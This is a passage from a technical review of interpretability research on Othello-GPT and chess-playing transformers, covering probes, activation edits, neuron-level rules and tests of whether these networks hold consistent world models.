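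To test whether an edit of this size changes the predictions simply by disrupting the network, Davis and colleagues added random vectors of the same length. The network's top choice stayed the same in 98.75 per cent of cases with the random vectors, compared with 0.05 per cent with the probe's vectors, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

In the main experiment they removed a piece from the square that the network rated most probable, and added up the probability of all moves legal on the new board. Without an edit the total was 0.41, because most of the probability still went to moves of the missing piece. With an edit it averaged 0.888, though edits built from sparse autoencoders hardly improved on 0.41. The edited network still gave about 11 per cent of the probability to illegal moves, compared with 0.3 per cent for the unedited network on the real board. An error count based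 on the top *N* moves can miss this remaining probability. Li and colleagues also compared the full probabilities with an even spread over the legal moves, and found a similar pattern to their error counts.

### Side effects on other squares

Editing one square can accidentally change another. Baldwin flipped the disc on A1 in a position where this should not have affected the legal moves, but the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal. The probe showed that the edit had also flipped B2, and B4 would have been illegal with both discs flipped.

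The probe's directions for A1 and B2 are not at right angles, so changing the activations along one also changes them along the other. Baldwin could not tell whether the network links the two squares or the probe had only learned that one often predicts the other. Li and colleagues added a penalty for changes to other squares, but it did not clearly reduce the errors.

The score counts the B4 case as a failure, even though the network's predictions fit the board the probe read after the edit. An error count alone cannot show whether the network failed to use its internal board or the edit produced the wrong board.

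### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit proves that the changed activations affect the predictions, and that later layers respond to the change roughly as the rules of Othello require. It does not prove that the network represents the feature the way the researcher labels it. Li and colleagues made their edits using a probe for black and white, although the network appears to store whether a disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent. If the player to move stays the same, switching a disc's owner also switches its colour, so the edit succeeds under either label. An edit also does not show how later layers compute the legal moves, or whether they use other information.

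In another experiment, Baldwin used a probe that identified which player was to move with over 99 per cent accuracy. When he reversed the player-to-move feature after layer 1, the following layers represented the board with most of the colours swapped, so the network evidently uses this feature to work out the board.

In the other experiment, he trained a network on games in which each player favoured one corner, choosing the nearest available move to it 80 per cent of the time. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99 per cent accuracy, but edits never fully removed the old preference, and they immediately disturbed the network's internal board. The same kind of probe reached 93 per cent on the original network, which had never trained on such players. Discs pile up in the favoured corner, so most of the probe's accuracy could have come from information about the board.

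*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) gives further reason not to assume that a network uses the board just because a probe can read it accurately. The paper searched for move sequences that would lead a network to predict illegal moves. Choosing sequences to mislead the board probe was not an effective way to do this, and when the network did predict an illegal move, the probe's board tended to agree with the real board rather than with the mistaken prediction.

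A failed edit is hard to interpret because the problem may be in the probe rather than the model. For one simplified version of Othello, Brodjian and colleagues could not edit the board reliably with either probe-based method, but they succeeded when they overwrote the activations with the output of their board-to-activations network. The Othello model could therefore respond to a new board, and the probe-based edits failed because they changed the activations in the wrong way.

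All these experiments also test only the next move. Brodjian and colleagues tracked the effect of an edit for longer in a network that predicts the paths of two moving discs. The first prediction after the edit fitted the new position, with a score of +0.61, but one step later the score fell to −0.63 as the predictions reverted to the recorded history. Othello-GPT also receives the original list of moves at each turn, so an edit that changes its next prediction may not last for the rest of the game.

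## Repeating the tests on chess transcripts and altered rules

Most of the evidence so far concerns one eight-layer network trained on random Othello games. Its board representation could be specific to Othello, to that network design or to random play, so other researchers have changed each of these and repeated the tests.

### Asking a chess network where its pieces are

A year before Othello-GPT, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on lists of chess moves and tested it without probes (*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, 2021). Their notation gives the square a piece leaves and then the square where it lands, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 is "f1b5". The network reads this as two words, so researchers can stop halfway through a move. They feed in the moves of a game followed by "f1", and the network has to predict where the piece on f1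 will go.

In a game that begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White's bishop on f1 can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1 as the bishop's destination, it probably hasn't represented the piece as a bishop, since bishops move only diagonally. If it predicts g2, it probably hasn't represented the white pawn there.

A player's choice of landing square also depends on strategy, so Toshniwal and colleagues added a more direct test. In training, they put the letter of the moving piece before some moves (15 per cent of them for the largest training set). They could then prompt the network with "N" for knight after the six moves above. The right answers are f3 and b1, where White's knights stand.

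They tested both prompts on 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into games outside the training set. After training on 200,000 games, the network named a legal landing square in 97.7 per cent of cases when the prompt gave the piece that the player had actually moved, and in 91.9 per cent when it gave some other movable piece. The version trained with piece letters located the pieces in 100 and 99.6 per cent of cases respectively. With only 15,000 training games, the rate of legal landing squares for the piece actually moved fell to 74 per cent. The errors also changed in kind as the training set grew (counts per 1,000 positions):

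| Training games | Move impossible for that kind of piece | Another piece in the way | Own king left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The network learns which piece is on the starting square much sooner than it learns how the other pieces restrict the move, which depends on several squares at once. As with Othello-GPT, though, good predictions alone do not prove that the network represents the board.

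### Reading and editing a chess board

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, examined such a network to see whether a board representation also forms when the training games were played by people. Linear methods had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on championship games, and he suspected that it had too few games to learn from. Far more chess games are available, and he trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer transformer on 16 million games from Lichess.

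These networks read games one character at a time in ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The notation usually gives the piece and the square it moves to but not the square it left, so the network has to work out, for example, which knight moved. The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. It also scored 64 per cent against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which plays at about 1300 on the Elo scale of playing strength. In a sample of 100 games, none matched a training game by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating games from its training set.

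For each square, Karvonen trained a linear probe to choose among 13 classes (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). On 10,000 new games the probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. The lower score is easier to reach than it seems, because a chess board always has at least 32 empty squares. Accuracy peaked after layer 6 in the 8-layer network, but the 16-layer network did not match that peak until layer 12. The deeper network used more layers to work out the board, rather than doing so early and using the extra layers to choose a move.

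Karvonen labelled pieces as mine or yours, following Nanda and colleagues, but he trained one set of probes on White's moves and another on Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so black and white labels would have worked equally well. His accuracies show that linear probes can read the board from the chess network, but not whether the network stores pieces as mine or yours rather than black or white.

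To edit the board, he deleted a piece that the network was about to move. If the network was going to push the pawn on c2, for example, he subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream and left the list of moves unchanged. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without the deleted piece. The edit raised the 16-layer network's share of legal moves from 40.5 to 92 per cent. Without it, the network mostly went on moving the missing piece.

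Karvonen's figures show that the edit did more than suppress the moves of the removed piece. It also affected how the network treated the rest of the board. Of the edited network's moves, 92.0 per cent were legal on the new board and 85.4 per cent on the original, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only because the piece had gone, such as moving a queen to the vacated square. As a side effect, the probe's reading of the other pawns became less distinct.

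Which layer is edited matters here much as it does in Othello-GPT. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the 8-layer network, the share of legal moves peaked at 85.5 per cent for the fifth layer and fell to 42.5 per cent for the last, barely above the 41 per cent with no edit.

### Player skill

Human games also differ from random games in that their players vary in strength. A network that predicts human moves should do better if it can tell how good the players are. Karvonen trained a probe on positions from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time. A probe on a random network was right 69.3 per cent of the time, so some of the evidence is easy to pick up from the text of the moves.

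He then tested whether this estimate affects play. He averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the activations or subtracted it from them as the network played. The table gives the network's percentage score against Stockfish at its weakest setting, with a draw counting as half a win. In the rows marked "random", each game began with 20 random moves.

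| Network and opening | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The gains after random openings are the best evidence. Subtracting skill might lower the score just by damaging the network, although it still made legal moves more than 98 per cent of the time. But adding skill after random openings made it win two and a half times as often, which damage is unlikely to do. Karvonen's explanation is that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves, and adding the skill vector restores some of the strength it already had. His skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low skill, which supports this. From the standard opening there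 is much less strength to restore, and adding the vector raises the 16-layer network's score by only 2.7 points.

### Fewer layers

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* kept random Othello games but varied the network, training versions with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads per layer. A linear probe's accuracy in reading the board at a given layer hardly depended on how many layers came after it. A probe on the first layer of the eight-layer network was 90.8 per cent accurate on relative colour, and a probe on the only layer of a one-layer network did about as well.

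The first layer's score is weaker evidence of a board representation than it seems, because the placement record in *How High Is 0.6?*, which ignores flips, already scores 0.808 on the same labels. If the two figures are roughly comparable, the first layer closes only about half the gap between that record and a perfect score, far less than the full network does.

To test whether each network uses the board, the researchers took a position with two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on the game with B, altered the activations at one layer until the probe's output matched the board that A would have produced, and compared the network's predictions with those it makes when A is played. These edits failed in one-layer networks, but in a network with four layers and one head per layer, they worked about as well as in the eight-layer network. The comparison is based on 50 games.

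The architecture largely explains the one-layer result. The probe reads the output of the only layer, and after that the output stage only takes weighted sums. To tell whether a move is legal, a network has to check for particular combinations of discs along a line, which a weighted sum cannot do. The network therefore cannot use a board representation that appears only after the last layer, however accurately a probe can read it.

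### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, made larger changes to the architecture. They trained seven language models on Othello, from the small GPT-2 to Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which have about 7 billion parameters each. After training on the full set of random games, every model had an illegal top move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Models first trained on ordinary text often did worse than those trained only on Othello, especially when there was little Othello data.

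They also looked for evidence of a board without using probes, which can pick up accidental correlations. Their method comes from research on translation, where the words of two languages can form similar patterns in the vector spaces of two separately trained models. Yuan and Søgaard take the final-layer activations of two Othello models on the same games and look for a linear map that turns one set of vectors into the other. In the supervised version, they specify which vectors come from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, a second network is trained to identify which model a vector came from, and the map is trained to prevent this. They then measure the cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and their counterparts, which is 100 per cent when two vectors point the same way.

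They report "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding" in their abstract and call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes gave. They use "grounding" to mean that a model can identify the right positions on a board. But the alignment procedure compares one model with another, without using a board, and it measures similarity rather than accuracy. In their results table, the unsupervised values range from 72.6 to 97.2 per cent and the supervised ones from 69.2 to 93.1.

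High similarity shows that two models have arranged their activations alike, but the similarity could have little to do with the board. Both models receive the same moves, so both could encode how far the game has gone and which squares are occupied. The models in the table had trained on only 20,000 games each, and on random games their top move was illegal between 27 and 38 per cent of the time, so the similarity did not come from having learned the rules accurately. The table also has no baseline from untrained models. For BART and Mistral on random games, the map trained without matched pairs scored 97.2 per cent and the map trained with them only 79.1, which is odd because matched pairs ought to help.

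The study shows that many kinds of transformer can learn to make legal Othello moves. Its evidence that the models represent the board is weaker than that of Li and colleagues or Nanda and colleagues. Both of those groups compared their probes with the true position and then edited the activations, while Yuan and Søgaard made no edits.

### Two sets of rules in one network

*MetaOthello* changed the rules. Its researchers trained networks of the same size as Othello-GPT on mixtures of two games, with 20 million random games of each. Besides ordinary Othello, they used three variants:

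- NoMidFlip has the usual rules for placing discs, but only the two discs at the ends of a flanked line flip.
- DelFlank starts from a different position. A player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and flanked discs disappear from the board.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled, so that the word for C4 might refer to G7.

The same move can therefore leave different boards. Suppose Black plays on square 1 of this row, and assume that the move is also legal in DelFlank because of another black disc nearby:

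| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | empty | white | white | white | black |
| Othello | black | black | black | black | black |
| NoMidFlip | black | black | white | black | black |
| DelFlank | black | empty | empty | empty | black |

The networks learned both of their games almost perfectly. To test whether a network kept a separate board for each game in separate parts of its activations, the researchers trained one linear probe on each game and compared the directions the two probes learned for the same square and state. For Othello and NoMidFlip, the directions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Othello and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, and rotating one set of directions as a whole to fit the other raised it above 0.90 in most layers. Some of that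 rise comes from the fitting itself, since even shuffled directions reach 0.68 after the same kind of rotation.

The more informative test used one game's probe to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game. This worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, even between Othello and DelFlank. The network evidently represents much of the board in a form that works for both sets of rules.

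Iago is the opposite case, because its rules are identical to Othello's and only the words differ. Before rotation, the directions for Othello and Iago were no more similar than chance (about 0.03). After rotation, the similarity was 0.98. The researchers then estimated one rotation from the activations, gave the network an Othello game, and rotated its activations at a single layer. The network then predicted the right moves under their Iago names, almost as accurately as if it had read an Iago game. This worked at every layer except the last, where no computation remains to carry the change through. The layout of the board inside the network therefore does not depend on what the squares are called.

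Sharing a board representation between games causes trouble because many lists of moves are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different positions, and the moves alone don't show which game is being played. The researchers found that the directions for the two games differ most on the squares whose contents are most likely to differ between the games. They traced the choice between the games to a short path through the network, in which the MLP in layer 4 marks the conflicting squares and one attention head in layer 5 passes the result on. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, the network normally gave 48 per cent of the probability to Othello's. Pushing the activations along this path raised that share to 68 per cent or cut it to 1 per cent, depending on the direction.

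Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal as Othello after ten moves. When given longer sequences that fit both games, the network treated them as Othello. A probe read the Othello board with about 99 per cent accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67 per cent. Such sequences hardly ever occur in the DelFlank training games, so keeping a second board for them would barely improve the network's predictions.

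The researchers trained each network only once. They also always mixed two games in equal parts, so the results may not carry over to uneven mixtures or to mixtures of more than two games.

### Where the board is readable but edits fail

Researchers could use probes to read the board from every trained network they tested in this way, in both chess and Othello, with human and random games, and under altered rules. Tests of whether the networks used this information gave much less consistent results.

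Brodjian and colleagues trained a separate network on each of three simplified versions of Othello. In two of them, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, either with flipping or without it. The third keeps the normal placement rule but removes flipping, and every game then fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern. Probes read the board well in all three versions, but each simplification made edits through the probes less effective. Edits worked much less well even in the version that combines flipping with the new placement rule, where the legal moves still depend on the whole board. Flips are rare in that version, at 0.27 discs per move compared with 2.2 in ordinary Othello.

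Brodjian and colleagues explain this by arguing that a network has to keep only the information about past moves that helps it predict the next one, and that this information need not take the form of a board. The clearest case is the checkerboard game, where a disc's square determines its colour. A network can therefore find the legal moves without storing colour, and a probe can still recover every colour correctly from which squares are occupied.

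This seems to conflict with the successful edits in DelFlank, which has a similar placement rule. But the two results are hard to compare, because the DelFlank networks had also learned a second game and *MetaOthello* edited all eight layers at once.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* provides the main evidence in chess against Karvonen's conclusion. It tested adversaries against 24 networks trained on random or human games. Against all twelve networks trained on random games, an adversary that tried to mislead the board probe forced fewer illegal moves than an opponent that moved at random. An adversary that aimed directly at illegal replies succeeded in at least 97 per cent of games. The researchers conclude that in most of their networks, the board that the probe reads does not causally affect the choice of move.

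However, their probes read the last layer. In Karvonen's network, edits to the last layer also had almost no effect, while edits to the fifth worked well. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether these networks form and use a representation of the board in their middle layers.

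## Tracing how Othello-GPT computes the board and legal moves

Editing Othello-GPT's internal board representation changes its predictions, but doesn't show how the network computes the board from a list of moves or the legal moves from the board. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suggested treating the board as an intermediate result and studying the two steps separately. Researchers can look for early circuits that turn moves into a board and late circuits that turn the board into predictions. A circuit is a group of heads and neurons that together carry out one computation.

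Othello-GPT processes every position in the move list at the same time, one layer after another, so it cannot keep one board and update it after each move as an ordinary program would. A head in layer 4 can read what layer 3 wrote at an earlier position, but not what later layers will write there. If the board after move 20 is complete only after layer 5, layer 5 cannot use it to compute the board after move 21. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take about 60 layers, one for each move in a game, and the network has eight. The blog post *othello gpt 1* (2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller network trained on six-by-six Othello, where this method would need 31 layers but about five seemed to be enough. Othello-GPT must therefore compute many boards in parallel from information that is still incomplete.

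### Empty squares

The easiest part is finding the empty squares, because each move names a square and that square never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues traced this to the attention heads in the first layer. When head *h* reads a move *m*, its weights determine what it writes:

PLAYED*ₕ*(*m*) = Emb[*m*] · *V*ₕ · *O*ₕ

Emb[*m*] is the vector that initially represents the move, and *V*ₕ and *O*ₕ are the two weight matrices the head applies to its input. Nanda and colleagues compared the resulting vector with the probe's direction for "this square is empty". The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 across the 60 playable squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, so the heads write something close to "not empty" for each square that appears in the list. A probe can tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before these heads act, and with 98.9 per cent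 accuracy immediately after them, before the first MLP.

That calculation uses only the weights, so Nanda and colleagues also checked what happens when the network runs. They took 4,569 partial games that included the move A4, replaced it with another move while keeping each game legal, and measured how much each first-layer head changed the reading of A4 as empty. Some heads mattered only when the current player had played A4, and others only when the opponent had. This is because these heads attend to every second move, and turns nearly always alternate, so each head picks out one player's moves. Their output therefore shows which squares are occupied and also who placed each disc, which the network needs to compute relative colour.

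The model handles the latest move differently. According to the working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the first MLP contains one "move detector" neuron for each playable square. The neuron fires when that square has just been played and writes "not empty" into the residual stream. The author checked the detectors by hand in 20 games. One attention head then carries the same information forward from one move ago, and another from two moves ago. For older moves, the note gives only indirect evidence that other heads do the same: they attend to the right positions and would write the correct information.

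The network may also repeat this work. In the six-by-six network, a probe can already read which squares are empty after the first set of heads, yet a head two layers later works out again whether D5 is empty. If D5 has been played, the head attends to that move and writes "not empty". Otherwise it attends to the first position in the list and writes "empty". *othello gpt 1* found no explanation for why the network needs this second computation.

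### Flipped discs

*How High Is 0.6?* found that the record of who placed each disc gives the right relative label for only about 81 per cent of squares. The network therefore also has to track flips.

Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also has a linear representation of which discs the latest move flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "not flipped". They therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe detects most flips and has few false positives. The score rose from 74.8 at layer 0 to 94.8 at layer 3 and peaked at 97.1 at layer 5. Subtracting the direction that represents "flipped" also changes the predicted moves, though less reliably than editing a disc's colour.

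If the network had the previous board and the list of flips, it could work out the new board with a few simple rules:

- A disc that was yours before your latest move is still yours.
- A disc that was mine and has flipped is now yours.
- A disc that was mine and has not flipped is still mine.
- The square you just played on is now yours.

Othello networks seem to represent both the previous board and the flip feature. In the six-by-six network, probes could read the previous board almost as accurately as the current one. But that doesn't mean the network starts from a complete previous board and then applies the flips, since it has to begin computing the current board before the previous one is finished. Nanda and colleagues call the flip feature a hint about the rest of the circuit and leave open how the network computes it.

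### A rule about one column

One way to compute colours without a finished board is to make many quick guesses and correct them later. The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one such guess in detail. The note uses letters for rows, so A4, B4, C4 and D4 form a line running inwards from the edge.

At one move, the network gave roughly equal probabilities to C4 being mine and yours after layer 0, but correctly classified it as yours after layer 1. Along the direction for "C4 is mine", the stream coming out of layer 0 contributed −0.07, the heads in layer 1 added 0.19, and the MLP in layer 1 added −0.77. So the MLP caused the change, and its largest contribution came from neuron 421, or L1N421. When this neuron fires, its output marks B4, C4 and D4 as not mine. It fired here because the opponent had just played A4.

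A move on A4 doesn't always flip discs in that column, so the author looked at the neuron's behaviour in 50 games:

| When a player plays A4 | Games | L1N421 | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 end up yours | 37 | fires | pushes them the right way |
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | stays off | none |
| B4 or C4 is still mine | 7 | fires | pushes at least one the wrong way |

The rule moves B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if A4 has just been played and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The author also found how the network checks B4. A neuron in layer 0 switches L1N421 off unless B4 was played before A4, and three attention heads pass on the information that B4 has been played. The note does not trace how the network checks C4.

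The rule tests whether squares are occupied when it should test who owns them. This makes sense so early in the network, since occupancy is almost settled after the first attention heads but colours are not. Testing occupancy instead of ownership also explains the seven errors. In one of those games, the network's representation of C4 was "yours" after layer 1, ambiguous after layer 2 and correctly "mine" after layer 3. In all seven games, the representation was correct by layer 4.

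The author conjectured from this example that Othello-GPT builds up its board from very many local rules like it. The evidence is narrow. L1N421 accounts for about 37 per cent of the change at C4, and the signal that A4 was just played accounts for about 60 per cent of L1N421's activation, so the traced rule explains only 20 to 25 per cent of one change at one square. Two other neurons contribute another 30 per cent and also push squares in that column towards "yours", which fits the conjecture. The author left a wider test to later work. Even if researchers found thousands of such rules, the network could also be running a single compact algorithm.

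### From the board to legal moves

Local rules are easier to recognise in the later layers, where colours are available. For example, Nanda used the probe to read the input weights of the layer-5 neuron that had led him to relative colour. The neuron appeared to fire when C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine. These squares lie on a diagonal, because he numbered the columns from 0. A disc on C0 would flank the one on D1, so the neuron detects one way C0 can be a legal move.

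*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* builds on earlier evidence that many neurons in layers 4 to 6 each detect patterns that make a particular square legal. A single layer has 2,048 neurons, enough for a separate detector for each of the 960 patterns that can make one of the 60 playable squares legal. A corner, for example, has 18 patterns, because a line can run from it in three directions, with one to six opposing discs before the player's own disc.

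Using the logit lens, Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's top predicted move is less often illegal in later layers. It was illegal 21.5 per cent of the time after the first layer, 4.9 per cent after the fifth and 0.1 per cent after the last.

After layer 5, the activations also distinguish why a move is illegal. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes there that could tell apart legal moves and three kinds of illegal ones: moves to occupied squares, moves that flank nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83. Cao and colleagues did not edit these directions, so the network may not use the distinctions. They also tried to detect illegal moves without training on labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. This measure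 ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

### Turning neurons into rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted a decision tree to every MLP neuron to find out how common rule-like neurons are. A decision tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The questions could concern the state of any square, the latest move, or which discs it had flipped. Each prediction used at most four questions, and the trees were trained on 6,000 games.

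A path through the tree for a neuron like Nanda's might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Is C0 empty? | yes | C0 is empty |
| Is D1 yours? | yes | D1 is yours |
| Is E2 yours? | no | E2 is mine or empty |
| Is E2 empty? | no | E2 is mine |

If this path ends in a high activation, the two negative answers about E2 combine into one positive statement, and the rule becomes "C0 is empty and D1 is yours and E2 is mine". If a neuron has several such paths, any one of them is enough for it to fire. A program can simplify every tree this way and then search for the neurons that respond to a given pattern.

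In layer 5, decision trees limited to four questions explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45 per cent. Deeper trees might explain more neurons, because a pattern with three opposing discs involves five squares and four questions cannot check them all.

A rule can predict a neuron's activation well even if the neuron doesn't affect the model's move prediction. To test for an effect, the researchers chose two three-square patterns that make each playable square legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They then set to zero the neurons whose rules matched one of the patterns. If the rules are right, this should hurt the prediction when that pattern makes the square legal, but hurt it much less when only the other pattern, the control, does. The table gives averages for the 48 squares outside the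 central four-by-four block.

| Effect of the ablation on the legal square | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in raw score | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Fall in probability (percentage points) | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Below 10 per cent of its original probability | 34.4 per cent of cases | 7.9 per cent |
| Below 1 per cent of its original probability | 7.7 per cent of cases | 0.76 per cent |

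The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns their rules describe. The tenfold difference in the last row is partly due to leaving out the 12 playable squares next to the centre, where the results were poor. With all 60 squares, the figures are 5.8 and 1.5 per cent. In more than nine cases out of ten, the square kept over 1 per cent of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to detect that the move is legal, as the researchers also conclude.

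Their other test replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. Predictions stayed accurate, whereas setting the same neurons to zero or to their average activations sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. This is better evidence for the rules than the ablation alone, because it shows that these neurons are important and that the short rules preserve most of what the neurons contribute. It provides little evidence about the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5, which the researchers left in place.

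### Legal moves before the board

If Othello-GPT always computed the board from the moves and then the legal moves from the board, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the complete set of legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this at each point in the game by recording the first layer at which the probe classified all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the logit lens ranked every legal move above every illegal one.

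Through the first half of the game, the board usually appeared in an earlier layer than the legal moves, as expected. In the opening, the two sometimes appeared together in the first layer, perhaps because there are few enough openings to memorise. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared before the board, and this became more common towards the end. In a growing share of late positions, the probe did not recover a completely correct board from any layer.

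A network doesn't need all 64 squares to find the legal moves, so the test might have been too strict. Nanda and colleagues repeated it, requiring only 90 per cent of the board, or only the squares that make each legal move possible. Late in the game, the legal moves still often came first.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that shortcuts are possible late in the game, when few squares remain empty and most of them are legal moves. A network could then do well by combining "this square is empty" with something simple about the neighbouring squares. But editing the network's internal board still changes its predictions after move 30, so a shortcut cannot have replaced the board entirely. The network might use both at once, or form a rough prediction in the early layers and refine it later with the board. It also predicts a larger share of illegal moves late in the game, which may reflect partial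 reliance on shortcuts or more errors in the internal board.

### Colours carried between moves

*Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model* (2025), Jim Maar's write-up of his bachelor's thesis, gives a different account of the early layers. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Maar found "flip" circuits that work across the whole board and carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. On this account, attention heads copy many of the colours from earlier positions, so the network does not have to work each one out again from a local rule.

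Maar also defines rules for flips. Each specifies a direction, a number of discs and an end square. The rule holds if that many of my discs have to flip in that direction before the line reaches the end square, which is yours. This is the actual flanking rule, whereas the rule for L1N421 only requires squares to be occupied. To apply the flanking rule, the network needs information about who owned the discs before the latest move, which it can get from an earlier position whose board is already partly computed.

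Maar's circuits suggest that a list of single-neuron rules could not describe the whole computation. The researchers who built the decision trees accept this, noting that their method cannot find his circuits and that the network may spread other computations across groups of neurons or attention heads. Their own results also support this, since more than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no short rule that fits well. Even the circuit around L1N421 depends on three attention heads for information about whether B4 has been played.

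The two accounts could both be true, though. Copying a disc's old colour is right unless the latest move flipped it, so the model still has to identify the flipped discs. Local rules could do this while the attention heads copy the colours of the other discs. Nobody has measured how much of the final board comes from each mechanism.

### Whether local rules rule out a board model

The best argument against calling this a model of the game starts from L1N421, a neuron that covers only one column and treats a disc that is mine as if it were yours. A person who understands flanking can apply it to any line on the board. If the board comes mainly from thousands of such neurons, the network has learned many correlations that usually give the right position. Late in the game, it may predict legal moves without using the position. On this view, the accurate probe readings show only how well the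 correlations work on ordinary games.

However, the network uses the output of these rules as a board. Edits work even on positions that no legal game can reach, so the later layers respond to the colours they receive, regardless of which early rules normally produce them. For example, a neuron that checks C0, D1 and E2 does not depend on how D1 came to be yours. It is also unclear what a more general algorithm would look like in an eight-layer transformer. A program can loop over the board and apply one instruction to each square in turn, but a network that checks all the squares at once needs separate machinery for each, so a researcher who examined it one neuron at a time would find a large collection of local checks. Those checks could still follow a single scheme, with the same rule repeated for every line, but nobody has shown that they do in Othello-GPT.

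Othello-GPT can have a model of the board and still compute it with local rules. But a world model has to include how the board changes as well as its current state. There is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the current board, but the rules researchers have found for updating it are approximate and specific to particular squares, and later layers correct the mistakes.

A program that applied the rules of Othello exactly would compute the same board, and so the same legal moves, for every order of moves that leads to a given position. L1N421 responds to which squares were played before A4, so a network built from rules like this might treat the same position differently depending on the order of moves, which can be tested.

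## Checking that the board model is consistent across games

Neurons such as L1N421 respond to which squares the players used earlier, so Othello-GPT might treat the same board differently depending on how the game reached it. Suppose Black opens with C5, White replies with C6 and Black then plays D6. Black could also have opened with D6 and played C5 after White's C6. Either way, Black has discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, White has discs on C6 and E4, and White's only legal moves are C4 and E6. A network with a consistent model of the game should allow the same moves after both sequences. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this consistency in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Of the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained, one passes almost perfectly and the other fails.

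### Legal moves without a board

A program can choose legal moves while keeping no record of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven makes a legal next move in more than 99 per cent of positions. They prove that a program whose next-move predictions were exactly right after every possible list of moves would have recovered the rules completely, but the example shows that nearly exact predictions do not imply a nearly correct model.

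Othello has a small version of the same problem. Opening with C5 and opening with D6 produce different boards, but White has the same three replies to both: C4, C6 and E6. A network that treated the two openings as identical would make no mistake on White's move, but it could make one on Black's next move. Black can play D6 after C5 and C6, but not after D6 and C6, because the square is already occupied. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, if two states of a game really differ, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, although it may be many moves long.

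A network can also be inconsistent even when a probe reads its state accurately. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 91 million random walks through the streets of Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The next turn it predicted was almost always possible, and a linear probe read the current intersection with 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers then compared different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The network always allowed the same next turns after both routes, but it allowed the same longer continuations only half the time.

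They also rebuilt a street map from the network's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. A map rebuilt from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the distortion.

### The compression and distinction tests

Networks give every move some probability, so the tests need a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent, and a continuation as accepted if every move in it is accepted.

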